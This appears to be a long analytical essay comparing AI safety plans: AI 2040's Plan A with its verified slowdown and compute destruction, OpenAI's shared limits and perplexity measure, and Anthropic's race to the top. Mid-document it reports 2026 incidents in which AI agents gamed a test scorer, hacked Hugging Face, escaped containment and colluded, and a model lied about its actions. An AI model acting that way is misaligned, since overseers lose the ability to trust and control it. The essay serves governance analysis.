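By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its compute. Astral Codex Ten gives a slightly lower figure, with 98.5% of chips found. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the world's compute, then 1% of it is 2.8 million H100s, nearly twice the capacity of the biggest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026. At peak speed, that many chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two days. Using hidden chips this way would be hard, because their owners would have to bring them together and power them without anyone noticing.

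The two governments then move the declared chips to licensed data centres that the other side may audit, and auditors at the factories make sure new chips go there too. All new training stops in the meantime, but companies may keep running existing models. During this pause, each side fits the other's data centres with devices that detect training. Most of the world joins by the end of the year, in a body called the Consortium.

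The authors calculate that a project using only the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It would have a tiny share of the world's compute, and the plan is meant to keep it from benefiting much from other people's progress. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) says the authors overwhelmingly expect a secret Chinese project to fail if inspectors do their job. But *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) says that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

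Much of the uncertainty is about whether someone could discover a far more efficient kind of AI. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a reader asked what would happen if a hidden project developed a more brain-like design. Another commenter replied that sudden improvements that work with very little compute have been rare. That is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but the deal has to last more than a decade.

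AI 2040 sets a deadline for the safety work partly because hidden projects would still make slow progress. It also expects the deal to decay, as arms control treaties have, and the hardware needed for dangerous AI to shrink until inspectors can no longer find it. It therefore aims to finish the safety work within a decade or two, and would consider the deal wasted if the pause achieved nothing in that time.

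### Total research transparency

In Plan A, AI research restarts in 2030 under a rule called "total research transparency". Companies must publish almost all of their research, including their algorithms and how they train each model. How customers use the finished models remains private.

The rule should let rival companies and independent scientists check whether a model is as safe as its developer claims. It should also make it hard for a government or a chief executive to train a model that is secretly loyal to them. Dozens of companies in many countries that are now behind would catch up with the leaders by copying the best methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) sums up the appeal in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

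Plan A rules out publishing the weights of the strongest models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and terrorists could then use it to design biological weapons. A hidden project could also use one to automate its own research. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from outperforming the top human experts to superintelligence in only two months.

Published algorithms would also help hidden projects, and nobody can recall them. Plan A therefore steers progress towards bigger computers instead of better methods. A secret project could not afford the computers, and governments could switch off a data centre if something went wrong. Most of the serious criticism of Plan A concerns the enormous stock of hardware this would create.

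### The ceiling and the handover

Between 2030 and 2035, Plan A would allow companies to build models up to a capability ceiling, which the United States and China would raise together. By 2035 AI would match the top human experts in every field, and the ceiling would stop rising. Developers would keep these systems contained and monitored in secure data centres until researchers could trust them.

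The AI systems then spend several years on alignment research. Eli Lifland, a co-author, compares the resources this would provide with those available if companies raced to superintelligence, and Hamamoto gives his figures.

| | Racing | Plan A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety (years of one H100's work) | 500,000 | 100 billion | 200,000 |
| Safety researchers' time (years) | 200 | 1 million | 5,000 |

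Much of this work would come from systems that might themselves be misaligned. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan is to use these systems first to make AI trustworthy enough to do honest research, and only then to rely on it for the harder problems. AI 2040 expects present alignment methods to work tolerably well on systems near human level. MIRI expects early systems to be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones to be too dangerous to use. Plan A depends on there being systems in between that are capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

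Around 2040, if researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them some of the state's most dangerous powers. An AI might control the nuclear missiles, for example, and refuse to launch them during a coup, while elected leaders kept control of ordinary policy. Developers resume work toward superintelligence only after this handover, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that they could wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it. The handover is the riskiest step in the plan because it is meant to be irreversible. By the end, people could no longer shut the systems down if the safety evidence turned out to be wrong.

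The slowdown would still transform the economy. In the story, American output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and machines do about 85% of all work, by value, by 2035. The government charges companies for permits to use compute and robots, and pays most of the money to American adults as a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $45,000 a year in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. The average payment to people elsewhere in 2035 is $9,000. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a year. The safety argument doesn't depend on growth that fast, but public support for the deal might, because the dividend would replace lost wages as the share of Americans with jobs falls to 17% by 2038.

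### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to punish a country that breaks the deal. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country's chips are within easy reach of the other's army. The host countries receive money, jobs and a share of the new industry. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

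Tom Davidson describes a second lock in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026). Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running, much as Aguirre's chips would need permission from their governors.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the arrangement as a version of MAIM. It should work better than MAIM because an attack is more likely to succeed, since the targets are in places chosen to be hard to defend, and carries less risk of nuclear retaliation than a strike on the rival's own territory. In the earlier game, this means q is higher and the part of k that comes from retaliation is lower. But k now also includes a loss that MAIM did not involve, because a country that destroys its rival's chips can expect to lose its own.

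### Plans B, C, D and S

AI 2040 compares its proposal with four others, which represent the main ways the United States might respond in 2029. The plans' letters follow a scheme that co-author Ryan Greenblatt published in 2025, which sorted plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much political will they needed. His Plan A required enough for an international agreement, while his Plan D was for a company where only a small group took safety seriously.

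In the 2026 version, Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects and use the extra lead to work on safety. Under Plan C, the leading American company slows down by at least a month, which shortens its lead, and a variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is to race at almost full speed. Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's median estimates for each plan, along with the range of odds that five of the authors give for each one happening. "Takeoff" here means the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could seize power.

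| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leader slows down | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

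Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C and D. By his estimates, every 10 percentage points of probability shifted from Plan D to Plan A would cut the overall risk of an AI takeover by 4.7 points. Even under Plan A, he estimates a 28% risk of takeover and a further 30% chance that people keep control of AI but the future falls short of great.

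The authors agree more about Plan A than about the alternatives. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. Kokotajlo therefore thinks Plan A raises the chance by at least 60 percentage points, while Greenblatt thinks it does so by at most 26. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view has much less reason to accept the plan's drawbacks than someone who shares Kokotajlo's.

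### The case for stopping altogether

Plan S, an indefinite halt much like MIRI's, would ban large training runs and research into better algorithms. The AI Futures Project takes it seriously, and one author wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A".

The main advantage of a halt is simplicity. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody was training new models, whereas the Consortium's regulators would have to judge, year after year, which new models and methods were safe. A halt would also avoid building the stock of hardware that makes a breakdown of Plan A so dangerous, and it would not commit anyone to a date for handing control to AI. In a discussion of *What’s the plan for Plan A legislation* (2026), one commenter called the prospect of doing so in barely more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent".

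AI 2040 favors Plan A over a halt (Plan S), arguing that even a well-run halt might collapse within about a decade. Alignment researchers would have learned less by then, with no stronger models to study, and the race would resume from a worse position. A hidden project would also gain on everyone else during a halt, while under Plan A it would fall further behind. AI 2040 says the choice depends on how stable a deal would be and on whether stronger AI would help with safety early on, so people who trust the deal and distrust the AI should prefer Plan S.

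Some supporters of a halt reject the assumption that nothing useful would happen during one. In the comments on the announcement, one argued that societies could use the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people would make the decision. An author replied that doing this for most of the population would be almost impossible within 30 years. If so, raising intelligence that widely would require a halt much longer than the authors expect.

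Another commenter criticized the transparency rule, arguing that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave away their discoveries, so governments should restrict publication instead of requiring it. The author answered that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would also create a problem between the two governments, because if inspectors from both countries discovered a way to build superintelligence on little hardware, each government could use it without the other knowing.

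### Dry tinder

Plan A slows software progress but lets hardware grow, so an intelligence explosion after the deal collapsed would be much faster than one in 2030. Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds the equipment for studying the fire out of dry wood.

He reads the authors' figures as implying that the world's compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100 times in total, and by roughly another 100 times by 2040. The authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The speed therefore rises with compute to the power of about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5.

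| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 times faster | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | about 600 times faster | less than a day |

The last row extrapolates a long way from a rough rule, and some steps may not speed up as much. But even if the rule overstated the speed in 2040 tenfold, the explosion would take about six days. Companies would also have a stock of banned algorithms that they had published but never used. A government that feared a rival might start an explosion would have a strong reason to start one first.

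How much the chance of the deal collapsing matters depends on the risk of racing now. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10% if the deal holds and 90% if it collapses with the chips intact. If d is the probability of such a collapse and c is the chance of a takeover in an immediate race, Plan A is safer when d is less than (c − 10%) / 80%.

| Risk of takeover in an immediate race (c) | Plan A is safer if the chance of collapse is below |
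|---|---|
| 90% (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 100% |
| 75% (Lifland's) | 81% |
| 45% (Greenblatt's) | 44% |
| 10% (Davidson's milder case) | 0% |

The 10% and 90% are illustrative, but the pattern holds for other values. Pessimists should accept Plan A even if they expect it to fail. People who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely by default could make things worse by adopting it.

Plan A relies on compute destruction to prevent the deal from collapsing with the chips intact. Davidson doubts this would work. Inspectors might need days to confirm that a country had cheated. By then the intelligence explosion could be over, or the country could have copied its new model somewhere safe. A country could also prepare to defend its overseas data centres, or secretly disable the locks in its chips. The arrangement would be even harder with three powers, because some of Europe's chips would have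 to be within China's reach, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Davidson worries most that a government might choose not to punish a cheat. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would discourage the victim from responding, because the victim would lose its own data centres. Chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, and by the 2030s these would make up most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to relax its export controls, and that the lobbying against destroying an economy would be far stronger.

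He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat believable, but governments would have to trust AI with this decision while they were still learning whether to trust it. A false alarm could destroy much of the world's industry.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. This would leave much less computing power to fuel a sudden speed-up in AI progress. Governments could also switch to building data centres later if needed, whereas few would agree to demolish existing ones. The drawback is that software improvements leak to hidden projects. Progress through hardware may also be safer, because large models can work well while writing out their reasoning in readable language, while smaller ones may need to reason in a form that people cannot follow. Davidson isn't sure which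 approach is safer, but leans towards beginning with software. A staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the plan's release, prefers a similar version that restricts compute, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years. The authors consider that version competitive with their own.

Thomas Larsen, who had the final say over the plan's text, thinks that building the data centres is a good idea only if rapid scaling has big advantages and both verification and compute destruction are reliable, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. He and Davidson therefore agree on what the plan requires but differ on how likely those conditions are to be met.

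### Who decides what is dangerous

The deal includes detailed rules for finding chips but very little on how governments would settle a disagreement about using them, whereas MIRI's draft treaty states who has a veto. AI 2040 says the parties would see each other's research and, if they disliked something, would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

This gap could stop governments from signing. Each would be giving its chief rival the power to cripple its economy, and would want to know what happens before anyone uses it. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a training run is dangerous. One side might also use the threat in a trade dispute, or think it could recover from the destruction faster than the other.

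A defender of the plan could answer that countries already dispute AI policy without any rules, and that they would do so better with full information. This is true while the stakes of each dispute are small, but less convincing for decisions such as whether to stop at top-expert level, where one country might expect to gain far more than another from continuing. A written voting rule would not remove that conflict, but it would give governments something to try before they threatened each other's data centres.

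### The charge of central planning

Krier objects that Plan A amounts to central planning, with a small elite deciding which research to allow, limiting the world's compute and robots, and collecting the money from the resulting scarcity. He also fears that the equipment for monitoring data centres would help governments repress people, because it is designed to catch countries that break the deal and does little to stop governments from abusing it.

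*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan has no central planner. Private companies would choose their own approaches to alignment, while regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous practices and publish their evidence. More companies would be at the frontier and more countries would have a say than now. The response adds that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see the same information.

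The reply is strong on research, where the plan leaves companies a good deal of freedom and ten extra years would allow far more trial and error than a race. But it understates the plan's other effects. A ceiling on capability, a five-year stop and limits on compute and robots go far beyond banning the worst practices, and the permits would make most citizens' income depend on the state. Its point about existing powers is also only partly right, because a government that has to order a company to hand over data faces more obstacles than one with equipment already installed.

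Krier's doubts about China are harder to answer. Under Plan A, the public in both countries would see what regulators do and why, which would be a large change for the Chinese state. Inspectors could check Chinese data centres without that change, but Chinese citizens would have much less protection against abuse than the plan promises.

### The American lead

AI 2040 predicts that China will want the deal mainly because it is losing, which makes the United States the harder country to persuade. The United States would give up much of its lead. The Forethought article cites the plan's figures, in which the US share of the world's compute falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. China would also match American methods, since all algorithms would be public. Davidson fears that if the deal then broke down, China might win the race and impose a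 single global dictatorship, but he thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

A country has less reason to sign the deal if it expects to win the race. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a country, the deal is worth 0.5, and losing the race or losing control of AI is worth 0. If t is the chance that someone loses control and w is the country's chance of winning if no one does, racing is worth (1 − t)w. A United States that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning would sign only if it put the chance of losing control above 44%. If it thought its chance of winning was 60%, that threshold would fall to 17%. China, with a 10% chance of winning, would sign however small it thought the chance of losing control was.

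A smaller American lead would thus make Washington easier to convince but China less eager. AI 2040 predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose the deal strongly and find reasons why a different strategy is better for the country. The US government's fear of losing control would have to outweigh both that pressure and the value of the lead while the United States was still ahead.

Since July the authors have moved towards starting with American regulation. Hamamoto reports that in August they suggested this might be better, with regulation then extended to other countries. The rules could bar companies from automating research with any model less than nine months old, or require them to use perhaps 25% of their compute for safety work that outsiders can inspect. The authors argue that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer strong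 models to copy and fewer leaked algorithms to use. Kokotajlo made a related proposal to a Senate subcommittee in September. He cited estimates that leading companies use about half of their compute for AI research and development, and argued that cutting this to about 10% would significantly slow the race.

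## OpenAI's plan: iterative deployment, then shared limits

Limits like the one Kokotajlo described to the Senate would bind companies such as OpenAI, which has published its own plans since 2023. Its original plan was iterative deployment, or gradual release. By the end of November 2026, it was also asking its competitors to agree to limit how intelligent AI may become.

### Why gradual release was supposed to be safer

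Altman argued for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. He wrote that a gradual transition would give the public and governments time to see what the systems could do, adapt the economy and write rules. OpenAI would also find problems in real use that it could not predict in a laboratory. He preferred to start early because of hardware overhang, a worry critics also raise about Aguirre's caps and Plan A. He reasoned that if AGI arrived soon, there would be fewer spare chips to turn a breakthrough into a sudden jump.

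The argument works only if each new system is a small step beyond the last and developers wait long enough between steps to learn from the failures. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI might eventually need outside review before training new systems, and that the leading developers might have to agree to slow the growth of compute.

Three months later, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in *Governance of superintelligence*. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain level of capability or compute. Companies would remain free to build weaker models without licences or audits. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree on a maximum yearly rate of progress.

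OpenAI rejected a complete halt, arguing that the benefits were too large, the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, and more groups were trying to build it. It said a ban would need "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. MIRI's draft treaty, which would register chips and track researchers, is close to that description. But the agency OpenAI proposed would have needed much of the same monitoring to find projects that stayed outside it.

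### Capability levels and the automated researcher

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, contains its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the early version's separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. Under the April 2025 revision, which has two levels, a model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open entirely new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

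The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that may loosen its rules in response to a rival cannot promise much on its own, which is the main problem shared limits would have to solve.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under OpenAI's own framework, fully automated AI research would count as Critical, meaning extremely dangerous, and the company has set no date for the safeguards it would need first. In September 2026 it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI could meet both commitments if its employees kept directing the automated researcher, but it also warned that people may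 struggle to monitor AI research as AI does more of it.

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's public advice was mostly about more distant systems. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, argued that AI about as capable as the systems of the time should spread everywhere with minimal new regulation, but that superintelligence needed different treatment. The recommendations listed in Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) include shared standards among the leading laboratories and public oversight in proportion to capability.

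### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of its agents during safety tests. The company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

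OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. They reported the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt, who also worked on Plan A, is at Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

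The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Some of the problems were impossible to solve honestly, and the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report. But cheating was useful only if the automated scorer accepted the result, so the agents spent days studying how to deceive it. On this account, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems as part of that research.

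Some agents also put the group ahead of their own results. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

These conclusions are tentative. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Cotra, who had seen the evidence, nevertheless wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

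### Two pauses and a shelved model

In August OpenAI slowed some of its research and paused, for two weeks, one kind of training for models meant for release. In September an agent gained limited access to the internet during training and used a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access restricted.

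During this pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

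Eleven days was enough to repair the containment, but probably not to find out why the models kept trying to escape it. METR would want to know whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

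OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

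OpenAI found a fault and held back a product, which is the best evidence that its checks can work. But Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A dishonest assistant is a poor product as well as a risk, so a harder test would be a model that customers liked but OpenAI's own researchers thought dangerous.

### Safety cases for training runs

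On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally become safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI is harder to analyse, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

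The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures that respond closely to the July attack. Developers would stop rewarding models for cheating, keep records that agents cannot alter, and have an alarm that can pause a run automatically. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, describes the approval process. Another team member writes a dissent identifying flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

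All of these people work for OpenAI, and most have reasons to want the run to go ahead. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He would treat an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems sensible, because a blocked attempt still reveals something about the model.

The September guidelines left out how OpenAI uses models after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, fills part of that gap. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. Alignment matters more as the model gains wider access.

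### Whether iterative deployment worked

OpenAI's 2023 argument relied on the assumption that most contact between a new system and the outside world would happen after release. In July, a system made contact with the outside world during a test, before society had any chance to adapt. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The policy arguably worked in a broader sense, because the failure happened while people could still recover from it and OpenAI changed its practices as a result. A developer that had kept its models secret until they were far stronger might have had a much worse first accident. But another agent still reached the internet in September, and OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, which left little time to learn from one model before releasing the next.

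A deeper problem is that developers can only learn from failures they notice. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If that continues, developers will learn less from each new model than from the one before, just as mistakes become more harmful. Releasing models in smaller steps would not fix this, because a model can hide its misbehaviour through many small steps.

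### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November responds to this problem by requiring developers to prove, at each capability threshold, that their safeguards are sufficient. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show how reliably their monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's actions and written reasoning.

Altman and Brockman's limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people could rise as safety techniques improved and human capabilities grew. They still want companies and countries to compete, but think common standards would stop careful developers from falling behind. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and asks every frontier developer to commit to the same. This goes further than its 2018 charter, which promised to stop competing with a safer project that was close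 to AGI.

The proposal is less specific about institutions than the 2023 one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI had said in October that pacing would combine agreements among companies with government action, and promised concrete proposals soon. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Altman called the November proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

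In 2023, Altman and colleagues argued that stopping superintelligence would be very hard because it gets cheaper to build every year. Their new plan faces the same difficulty with any developer that refuses to join, because a shared limit is a temporary stop at a higher level.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

Any such limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed one on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. To calculate it, one takes the probability p that the model gave to each actual next token in text held back from training, averages −ln p over all the tokens, and raises e to that average. Pachocki reports the average itself, which he calls log-perplexity.

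Suppose that two models each predict the same three tokens.

| Token | Model A's probability for it | −ln p | Model B's probability for it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.11 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.69 | 55% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.61 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 0.80 | | 0.70 |

Model A's perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Model B's perplexity is about 2.0. Pachocki associates changes of this size with large changes in what a model can do. The percentages in the next table show the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gives the correct token, calculated from his scores on the usual assumption that they use natural logarithms.

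| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. He considers this urgent because AI could rapidly improve training methods as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

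Unlike a fixed compute cap, a limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms, which lower perplexity and let developers train more capable models with the same compute. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop on reaching the limit, whereas most dangerous capabilities show up only in tests afterwards.

### The flaws in the measure

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining (the initial training on text), especially the large gains from letting models reason step by step. And nobody knows the lowest possible score.

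The thresholds would be hard to space because the lowest error a model could reach is unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not reach zero error. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further drop of only 0.05 would remove half of what remained. Limits at equal intervals would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

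The gains from reasoning are a more immediate problem. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same on OpenAI's chart, though they were released almost three years apart. Over that period, nearly all of the company's progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress.

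The July attack suggests a similar weakness. Using OpenAI's test data, Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model and said this was in the same range as the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, at least one of the models involved in the attack scored slightly above 0.8. Pachocki says transformative cybersecurity abilities arrive at scores below 0.8, so a first limit there would probably not have stopped that model.

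Companies can be compared when they share data and a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Microsoft had both, so it could make its comparison. For other comparisons, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring error per byte of text, which would remove the effect of different tokenizers. OpenAI also measures its scores on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart may be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

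Perplexity also does not measure a model's ability relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Two models with the same perplexity could exceed human experts by very different amounts, depending on their later training. Developers would therefore need other tests to set such a limit, and the hard part would be deciding how to weigh them.

A binding limit would also give developers close to it a reason to want a worse score, whereas companies normally want to look good on benchmarks. A developer could, for example, train less on the kind of text used in the test and improve the model elsewhere. Inspectors would need varied test data that developers had not seen, and access to the models before later training. Pachocki has not proposed who would do this inspection, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set neither a first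 limit nor a date for one.

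## Anthropic's plan: from a race to the top to pacing

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed that a careful company at the frontier could make the rest of the industry more careful. Amodei still believes this, but in the autumn of 2026 he began to argue that every leading developer, including Anthropic, should slow down. He published the second of his two essays on the subject on 30 November, the same day OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits.

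### Three cases for alignment

Anthropic explained its early reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and was not confident that this would go well. Since nobody knew how hard alignment would be, it planned for three cases.

In the optimistic case, existing alignment methods are largely sufficient. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The main risks would be larger versions of today's problems, such as misuse. In the intermediate case, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can align a system much more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence for this, raise the alarm and help prevent the development of dangerous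 systems.

Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three cases. It expected to learn which was true partly by studying strong models, because some problems may appear only in models near human level. The need to study such models was its main reason for building a technology it feared.

The plan therefore depends on Anthropic recognising the pessimistic case and saying so, although it earns its income by selling ever stronger models. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, wrote in his notes that he found the essay unpersuasive because it does not discuss incentives. Founders, funders and employees have strong reasons to speed up, and he thinks any claim that they will resist needs a long justification. He also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

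### The race to the top

Amodei answers Matuschak's second question with what he calls the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this means that Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to copy it. It does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

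Something like this happened in September, when Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access on the same day that Amodei did, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

But rivals can copy a company's speed as well as its safeguards. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence while setting a safety standard he considers still far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise others' standards from second place. If so, the theory justifies staying near the frontier but not pushing it forward.

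### Handing the work to AI

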